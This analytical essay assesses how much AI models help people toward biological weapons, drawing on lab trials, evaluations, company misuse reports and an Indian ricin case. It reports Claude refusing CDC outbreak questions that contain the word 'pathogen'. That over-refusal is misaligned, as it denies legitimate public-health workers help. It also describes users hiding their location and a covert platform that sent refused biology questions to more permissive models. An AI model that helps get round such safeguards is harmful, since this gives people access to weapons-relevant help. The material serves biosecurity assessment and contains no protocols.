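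The company also asked biologists to plan for a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, reports that expert graders found no plan that was both credible and much improved by the model. The model tended to suggest complicated approaches rather than practical ones and was poor at distinguishing workable ideas from unworkable ones. This weakness is serious, especially for novices, who are the least able to make up for it.

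SecureBio's scientists noticed something similar during about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5. The model proposed a series of experiments that closely resembled an unpublished study one of the scientists knew about. But it also misread a published paper and kept defending its mistaken conclusion until somebody pointed out the error. SecureBio later judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with research that could also be used for weapons, although the model still needed human judgement.

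These results suggest that AI helps experts with planning more than it helps other people, at least for now. An expert can reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones. Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates already account for most of the risk, so help for them could matter even if novices still cannot carry out an attack.

Companies have nevertheless become less willing to say that their models are harmless when novices use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices. The companies did not claim to have shown that novices could succeed. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests, says that the company already treats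 several models as a significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and that it now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers.

### Designing new sequences

LLMs mostly help people use what biologists already know. Biological design tools could in principle produce something new, so some people worry that these tools will raise the worst possible death toll as well as the number of possible attackers.

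In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. They judged that existing tools could design relatively simple things, such as proteins (including toxins), and could suggest changes to existing organisms. But they concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and that scientists lacked the data to train one. They also stressed that anything designed on a computer must be physically made before it can have any effect.

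Part of that judgement is now out of date. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026. The team made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This was the first time anyone had used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that could reproduce.

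The result is far from a new human pathogen. The researchers started from a well-studied phage and trained their model further on its relatives. The phage's genome is only about 5,400 letters long, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. Roughly 19 out of 20 designs failed, and the team had to test them on bacteria to find out which ones worked. Testing whether a virus spreads between people would be far harder, because that depends on the human body and on how people behave, neither of which can be observed in a dish of bacteria.

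AI can now design a working virus, but it still seems true that nobody has shown a tool able to design one with a chosen ability to spread among people or make them ill. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes recent progress in protein and genome models as continued but incremental in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). One of its examples is a protein-design program that runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Faster design doesn't much help an attacker whose main difficulty is making and testing the result.

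More immediately, LLMs are learning to operate these tools. Until recently, a user needed to know which program to choose, how to prepare the data and how to interpret the output. An AI agent, an LLM that can run software and carry out a series of steps on its own, can now do some of this. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is about the risks of combining agents with these tools. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and its versions achieved on average 82% of the originals' performance. If agents keep improving at this, limiting access to a dangerous tool may not help much once the paper describing it is public.

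Biological AI tools have few protections against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* cites assessments in which 23% of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and about three in five of those were fully open. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These figures don't measure whether someone misusing a tool could turn its output into a weapon.

### From a correct answer to a working experiment

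A test question describes a problem that somebody has already noticed, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem before asking a model about it. Cells may look slightly unhealthy, or a sample may have picked up the wrong microbe, and a person who doesn't recognise the signs won't know what to ask. Some VCT questions include photographs, which helps to test whether a model can interpret images, but the person who wrote the question still chose a photograph that shows the problem.

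Grading a written plan doesn't test tacit knowledge either, because graders can find only the mistakes in the plan itself, not the ones somebody would make while following it.

Brent and McKelvey think people overstate this barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to make a bomb, and argue that a model can put most of the elements of such a success into words. The example shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, given Danzig's contrast between following a chemical recipe and growing bacteria. One success is also little evidence of how many others tried and gave up.

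Written tests can also make AI look less useful than it is. Most question sets give a model one chance to answer, but a real user can describe what went wrong, send a picture and try again. Suppose a project involves five difficult problems and a model has a 57% chance of solving each, which is about the best VCT score. The chance of solving all five at the first attempt is 6%. If the user gets a second, independent attempt at each, the chance rises to about 36%. But second attempts take time and materials, and a model that gets a problem wrong may repeat its mistake.

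Zhang and colleagues call it "an urgent open question" whether their results transfer to physical laboratories. When other researchers had novices do laboratory work with models from the same period, the models helped them much less than in the written tests.

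## Laboratory trials with novices

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has run the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with almost no lab experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use LLMs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported that 5.2% of the people with LLMs completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

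Some readers concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge still keeps novices from doing this kind of work, even with a chatbot's help, in which case better models will change little. Others concluded that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, in which case the result may already be out of date.

### How the trial worked

The trial excluded anyone who had spent more than two weeks doing relevant lab work. About four in five participants were undergraduates and half were in a biological field, so they probably knew more biology than most of the public. They worked 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total) and received hourly pay, plus a bonus if they completed the protocol.

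All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before the team randomly split them into two groups. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and videos. The LLM group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so the LLM group had it for only about the last two weeks.

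The team gave participants a goal for each task but didn't teach them the lab work. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert for help.

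The trial had five tasks. The warm-up was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself, and Active Site notes that it is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The tasks used unrelated materials so that together they could not produce anything dangerous.

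The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance. These precautions make it unlikely that the researchers' expectations shaped the result. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Righetti, who made the estimates of how many people attempt biological attacks, was one of the trial's two senior authors.

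### What the novices achieved

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with LLMs and five of the 76 in the internet group, which did not have them. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is the internet group's 6.6%, the data are compatible with LLMs cutting it to less than 2% or raising it to about 17%.

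The interval is wide because so few people succeeded that one or two more could change the result. If two more people in the LLM group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have suggested that AI helped slightly. The team had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would succeed. It calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one.

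More people succeeded at cell culture, so its result is easier to interpret: 53 people succeeded with LLMs and 42 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, even with a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and is easier to pass. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with LLMs and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out the others can make the two groups less alike, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one result will be significant by chance. The LLM group also finished cell culture about six days sooner, with fewer attempts.

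Because so few people had finished, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model, the true value had a 95% probability of being in that range. The probability that LLMs helped at all was 86% under the same model. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

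In written tests with models from the same period, Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs made novices about three and a half times as accurate. Much of that advantage seems to have disappeared in the laboratory, although the two studies used different people and different tasks.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group did better at all but one, the final step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a later step must have completed the earlier ones, so one early advantage can show up at every later step. A model of how far each person got is more informative, and it put the chance that LLMs helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. LLMs probably did help people to start and to get further, but nobody knows how many more would have finished with extra time.

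The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Based on the percentages, 23 people produced the virus and 26 completed the cloning. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect about four people to have done both, but nine did. Some novices were evidently much better than others. An attack needs only one capable person or group, so the effect of AI on the most able novices may matter more than its effect on the average novice. The researchers found no kind of person who gained more from LLMs, but they had enough successes to check this only for cell culture.

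### Wrong advice

People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts each per day, but their belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, people in the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

One explanation, which Hong and colleagues suggest, is that videos convey tacit knowledge better than text does. A video can show how to move a sample without contaminating it, or what healthy cells look like. They also found that models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials during the cloning task. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People with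 LLMs asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the LLM group's conversations and lab notebooks to see how much this mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) focused on the part of the cloning task where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. A person can do this entirely at a computer, so it doesn't require manual lab skill.

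The success rate for the practical part of the task was about 41% in the LLM group, about twice the 21% that the trial's original count implied. The lower figure assumes that all 56 of the group's 60 people who requested the correct materials knew what to do, and only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. In the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

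With better advice, about 25 people might have completed the cloning, assuming that all 60 had used the right pieces and method and that 41% of them had then succeeded. That is roughly a third of the LLM group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Better advice about cloning would also not have helped with virus production, a separate task for which the team supplied the DNA and at which only 18% of the LLM group succeeded.

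Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. Their analysis is good evidence that wrong advice was part of the problem and that this part is shrinking. It doesn't show how well novices would carry out the better advice.

### The Los Alamos pilot

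A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produced a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their task was to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein, which takes about three days.

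On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear by chance about one time in four. Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded. That should bring the totals to four with AI and two without, but the paper reports three without. The staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden part of AI's effect or added to it. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it had too few people for statistically significant results.

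The study's observations of how people used AI are more useful than its success rates. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted speech and video. They expected beginners to like it, but the volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on the text. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, warns that such a confident mistake can tempt somebody to improvise unsafely. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

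### How strong is the skill barrier?

The two studies bear on a common objection to fears about AI and biology, which is that people who want to make a pathogen already have more instructions than they can use but lack the practical skill to follow them. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with bacteria seems to fit this view. So does the trial, in which about 95% of people with a fully equipped laboratory and some of the best AI models of the time did not complete the core tasks.

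Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than introducing genetic material into cells and hoping for the best. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

Results varied by task. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, even though it is close to what people usually mean by tacit knowledge. Scientists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Fewer than one in five people in either group completed the cloning, where much of the difficulty was making the right choices at a computer. So novices can learn some practical skills from videos and repeated attempts,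 and some of what looked like a lack of skill was a lack of good advice. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because both groups found virus production hard.

The participants also had less time than a determined attacker might have. Their 156 hours equal about four working weeks, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions. Somebody who worked full-time for three months would have about 500 hours, and could also ask questions on forums or invent a reason to email a scientist. But Righetti estimated that most novices would give up within three to six months. More time would also help people without AI, so it would raise the chance of success but might not raise AI's contribution to it.

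In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The team supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without drawing attention. It also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project without more expertise or resources. An attacker would also have to choose, handle and release something dangerous. The success rates of 5% to 7% are therefore far higher than a novice attacker's chance of producing a weapon.

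It is less clear how these omissions affect the estimate of AI's contribution. An LLM might help more with organising a project than with lab work, in which case the trial understates the uplift. Or the hardest part might be obtaining materials that suppliers won't sell to a stranger, so better technical advice would make little difference. The lack of safety classifiers could make the trial overstate what an attacker would get from the public version of a company's model, though an attacker could avoid such filters by using an open-weight model.

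In Righetti's scenario, an AI that coaches novices through everything increases the number of capable people about elevenfold. The trial's estimates for the core tasks reach only about 2.6-fold at the top of their ranges. The comparison is loose because his scenario also included help with planning, but it is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not yet coach novices that effectively.

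### Novices or trained people

Some researchers think the debate pays too much attention to novices. Someone with a biology degree may be stuck on only one or two problems, so good advice could be enough for them to succeed, while a novice needs help with almost everything. If so, AI will enable trained people to succeed before novices can, and trials with novices will give a late warning.

Aum may have had this sort of problem, since the head of its work on bacteria had studied virology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may be able to use AI to fill such gaps, and that how much AI helps may depend on how much a person already knows.

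The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti's central estimates imply about 0.045 serious attempts a year by biologists with doctorates and about 2.6 by everyone else, or nearly 60 times as many. For the two groups to contribute equally to the risk, a biologist's attempt must therefore be about 60 times as likely to succeed. Without AI, the gap in success rates may well be that large, and in his baseline biologists account for most of the risk. They would still do so if AI raised everyone's chances by the same factor. Novices would become the main concern only if AI raised their chances by a much larger factor.

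The laboratory trial found no help on that scale, which suggests that trained people still matter more. But nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of how much LLMs help trained people in a wet lab. Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, and suggest that novices may have gained less because they were less able to judge the AI's suggestions. This is plausible, but researchers have not tested it by giving both groups the same laboratory work.

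Such a trial would be difficult to run. In a post about the lessons of the Active Site trial, a member of the team who worked at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, explains that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do. Researchers could address this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with an LLM and one without, and comparing the two results.

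AI may also make experts more dangerous without making them more likely to succeed at an established procedure. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use AI agents to test far more designs than before, and that automated laboratories may eventually do the physical work and return the results to the model. If that happens, tacit knowledge will matter less to anyone with access to such a laboratory. A trial in which novices do everything by hand provides little evidence about this possibility.

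### Trials with newer models

As of early November 2026, there appears to be no published wet-lab trial of novices using models released in 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues still treat such trials as yet to be done. The best laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The delay is partly because these trials are slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. METR recommends a new trial about every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, rather than money.

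Meanwhile, companies continue to develop tests that need no human participants. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 tasks based on the raw results of routine experiments. OpenAI chose them because real lab work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer than textbook questions to the problems a novice would face, but they still don't test novices themselves.

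Newer models will probably help novices more than those of mid-2025 did, because they give better advice and people are getting more practice with them. How much more is hard to guess. Repeating the trial might not show how much, unless it was larger or the novices had more time. If 6.6% of people succeeded without AI and twice as many succeeded with it, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of the original size would probably detect a rise of 15 percentage points, the METR post's example of a larger uplift.

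## Misuse attempts reported by AI companies

The volunteers in laboratory trials have no wish to hurt anyone. Evidence about whether people with worse intentions ask AI for help with biology comes mostly from the companies that run the models, because they can examine what their customers ask. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might also help a weapons programme. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence before.

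### Anthropic's five cases

The users in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The company says the users got around the rules that keep Claude out of certain countries, and that at least four of the five projects had some connection to a state.

| Subject of the research | Who the users appeared to be | What help Claude gave |
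|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Civilian researchers planning to work at a military institute | None with the grant application, which a safety filter blocked; later, editing of research write-ups |
| Bird flu | A researcher at a credible institution | Planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | Somebody writing for a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
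| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Work on a catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones |
| Toxins and a protein from a dangerous virus | A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of toxins on a computer, and progress reports |

The chikungunya proposal was for "gain-of-function" research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. When Anthropic investigated the blocked request, it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, covert access to American AI models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operators returned within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models as well, so scientists could get answers even when Claude refused.

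It is hard to say how much difference Claude made. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, and the company judged that the models' help was limited and mostly clerical. Claude contributed more to the orthopoxvirus application, supplying the central hypothesis and the study design. But the laboratory already had trained staff and secure facilities, so an hour of drafting with Claude may have saved them weeks of desk work without enabling them to do anything they couldn't have done before.

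### Ordinary science or weapons research

Anthropic could not tell what the research was for, because the same knowledge can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. A scientist who learns which genes help a virus evade the immune system could use the result to weaken the virus or to strengthen it. The stated aim of the orthopoxvirus project was to weaken a virus, and the venom project was a search for painkillers and antidepressants.

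Asking the scientists might not settle the matter either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The company also argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually not very sophisticated, so more capable would-be attackers will look like ordinary scientists. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, also stressed that users rarely ask outright for a bioweapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

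This is true, but an innocent appearance can't count as evidence of guilt. Anthropic therefore relied on context, such as the link to a military institute and the attempts to conceal things. I expect some of that concealment from harmless users too, since a cancer researcher in a country where Claude is unavailable would also have to hide his location. The fifth case is odder, because the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins and proteins vaguely in official progress reports. Military secrecy would explain that, but so would a wish to protect unpublished work.

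Some biologists think Anthropic made too much of the cases. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. His point is strongest for the orthopoxvirus and venom projects. It is less reassuring about bird flu, because basic biology can still be dangerous. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals, and a version that spread easily between people could start a pandemic whatever its creator intended.

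Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of "adversarial" states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, and described most as ordinary civilian science and a smaller number as having notable potential for misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* did not make this distinction and presented all of them as potentially concerning. We also can't multiply 35 by 12 to get a yearly total, because a research project usually lasts longer than a month.

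A filter that cannot detect users' intent will also block people who are trying to prevent disease. Earlier in 2026, Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen" from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was tracing an outbreak on a cruise ship, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This would help the CDC, but someone would still have to decide which governments' laboratories to trust.

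### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 models

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has put stronger restrictions on the most capable ones.

In 2025, several AI companies warned about novices who might recreate a known weapon. Anthropic's new statement extends its doubts to experts, who need much better advice than novices do.

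None of the five biology cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and the bird flu researcher used models that the company considers incapable of expert-level work. The cases therefore can't confirm the fear about the newest models, but they do show that trained scientists want such help enough to go to some trouble for it.

### The users OpenAI flagged

Hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and some got detailed answers, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts in biology and terrorism later read the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police. The Journal based its account largely on interviews, including with current and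 former employees of AI companies.

The instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high-school student to follow. That is alarming, but most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at much safer tasks even with a chatbot's help. The experts' review also did not compare the instructions with what the same people could have found in a library or through a search engine.

The dates of the conversations are unclear. Pearl puts them in the summer of 2025, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they had been going on since then, and *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, from a Romanian news site, dates the ones that experts examined to early 2026. OpenAI's models and safeguards changed a lot over that period, so the answers may not reflect what ChatGPT would say now.

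OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. A spokesperson said its safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The Journal also reported that executives had told staff not to make the models refuse too often, because that would hinder health researchers. Given the CDC's experience with Claude, this looks like a real trade-off, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its customers happy.

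People also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

### When companies tell the police

OpenAI says it reports a conversation when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm. It refers 15 to 30 cases of potential violence a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of earlier Journal reporting. Some employees wanted to report more cases, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy.

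One user asked how to make ricin, received detailed instructions and then mentioned wanting to kill his or her parents. The Journal reported that OpenAI closed the user's account without alerting the authorities. The company may have had reason to think the user was joking. But the reported facts include a request for the means to kill, a stated wish to kill and specific targets, and it is hard to see what more a company should need before alerting the authorities.

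Most cases will be less clear. Righetti's central estimates imply that two or three people a year, worldwide, make a serious start on developing a virus as a weapon. Suppose OpenAI flagged 300 people in a year, including three such people. The police would have to investigate 100 people, on average, to find each serious one, and the other 99 might include novelists, students and people testing the chatbot's limits. Would-be poisoners are probably more common, so the share of flagged people who are serious would be somewhat higher.

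The word "imminent" also fits a threat to shoot people tomorrow better than it fits a biological plot, which can take many months. The plotter might be entirely serious and still not be close to hurting anyone when the company reads his messages. If the company bans him then, the only people watching him lose sight of him, and he can open an account somewhere else.

US law lets companies decide whether to report threats. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic's blocking was also voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory reporting. Digi.no describes a May 2026 bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would make companies report evidence of dangerous threats. A June bill, which may be the same one, would give developers seven days to report biological and similar safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to DonanımHaber's *Wall Street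 Journal*. A report to the Commerce Department would help the government learn how common such incidents are, but would do less to stop a particular person than a call to the police.

### What company records leave out

None of these accounts describes a user who went on to produce a weapon, but a company would not necessarily know if one had, because a conversation with a chatbot usually ends before anything happens in a laboratory. Anthropic says its cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help.

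The records also include only what the companies notice. Anthropic designed its filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so the filter did little to hinder the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin projects. The company found those projects anyway, but it can't count the ones it missed. It also can't see what people do with open-weight models. The most careful attackers have the strongest reasons to use those models, so they may be the least likely to appear in any company's records.

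Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Employees of AI companies told the Journal that requests about mass-casualty attacks were increasing. That could mean that more people want to carry out such attacks, or only that more people use chatbots and companies have become better at spotting these requests.

### The lone novice and the trained scientist

None of Anthropic's five cases involved the usual imagined AI-enabled bioterrorist, whom Hindustan Times describes as a malicious person with no scientific expertise and "an axe to grind". The users in those cases had training, colleagues and in some cases suitable laboratories, but no known wish to kill. At least one of OpenAI's users did express such a wish, though nothing suggests that this person had the skill to make a contagious pathogen. People have been protected so far because the skill to carry out a biological attack and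 the wish to do so have rarely occurred in the same person. The reported cases fit that pattern, and no published case shows AI giving the necessary skill to someone who wanted to kill.

However, we can't infer from the five cases how common novices are, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and its 30-day search targeted state institutions. A novice who types a crude question and gets a refusal wouldn't be notable or likely to turn up in such a search.

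Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies expertise people already have. Specialists in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* warned that chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of trained scientists. Transformer notes that Amodei also fears experts could cause destruction on a larger scale than before. The cases fit this view better than they fit the scenario of a lone novice. But most of the help that Anthropic describes saved experts time, and according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of models like Claude on biosecurity relatively limited.

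State scientists present a different danger from terrorists. A government that wanted a weapon could already hire experts, and a contagious weapon could infect its own population. If AI speeds up a state laboratory's work on bird flu, an accident may be more likely than an attack to kill many people.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of these ChatGPT users' requests were about poisons. Poisons, especially ricin, were also common in biological plots before chatbots existed. If these users are at all typical, AI has not yet changed what most would-be attackers look for.

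## Small attacks as the likelier first biological event

If most people who ask chatbots for this kind of help ask about poisons, the first biological attack linked to AI will probably be a poisoning. It could also be a local release of a pathogen that does not spread from person to person. Either would probably kill few people or none, so it wouldn't meet the prediction's threshold of at least 100 deaths.

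### Why a small attack would probably come first

A poisoner can skip several of the steps that make a contagious weapon hard to produce. He doesn't have to keep a microbe alive or make sure it can pass between people, and harming one person is enough for a small attack. The record fits this. About two-thirds of the 123 biological events that Tin and colleagues counted involved ricin, anthrax or botulinum toxin. Neither the Rajneeshees nor the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters used an agent that could start an epidemic.

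Suppose there are ten attempts with toxins for every attempt with a contagious pathogen, and that one in five toxin attempts harms somebody, compared with one in 100 pathogen attempts. A harmful toxin attack would then come first about 200 times out of 201. If AI made the pathogen attempts ten times as likely to succeed and didn't help the toxin attempts at all, a toxin attack would still come first about 20 times out of 21. These figures are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to reverse the order.

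However, people who choose an easy attack need AI less, so AI will not have helped with many of the poisonings linked to it. An attack that depended on AI might be harder to carry out, and might come later.

### The ricin case in India

The nearest thing to a real example is a case now before a court in Ahmedabad, in the Indian state of Gujarat. In November 2025, after a tip-off, the state's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad with three pistols in his car. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that he had allegedly turned his home and his restaurant into a laboratory for making ricin. Police traced two other men through his phone, who had scouted locations in Delhi, Lucknow and Ahmedabad.

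India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), which handles terrorism cases, took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges in May. It alleges that the three men planned to poison people in public places and worked for handlers abroad with links to Islamic State. The agency says the doctor's handler promised to make him the group's leader in South Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* reports that the charges fall under India's main anti-terrorism law, its criminal code and its Arms Act.

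In August a judge refused the doctor bail, reasoning that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is and that the home laboratory and the guns made his intentions clear (Chavda, 2026, *અમદાવાદ*). In November the court formally charged all three men, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026), but it has yet to hear witnesses, so everything about the plot remains an allegation.

It is unclear how far the doctor got in making ricin. Shortly after the arrests, an official told ThePrint that the doctor had started but not finished, and that nobody yet knew how pure the poison was. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) says investigators concluded that he had not isolated ricin. ETV Bharat reports that prosecutors have since presented evidence of ricin on a machine. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because ricin on a machine doesn't show that he had purified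 enough to poison anyone.

The evidence for the claim about AI is weaker. It comes from *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment by the private firm Indago, which says the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. But Indago also says he followed detailed instructions from his handler, and the NIA did not mention AI in the allegations reported by Hindustan Times and in the state broadcaster's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (News On AIR, 2026).

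The alleged handler was a human expert, or somebody acting as one, who coached the doctor from a distance, which is the role Karnofsky expects a future AI to fill. If the handler supplied the method and ChatGPT did only what a search engine could have done, AI made almost no difference. Prosecutors could settle much of the question of how ChatGPT helped by producing the doctor's conversations with it, if they have them.

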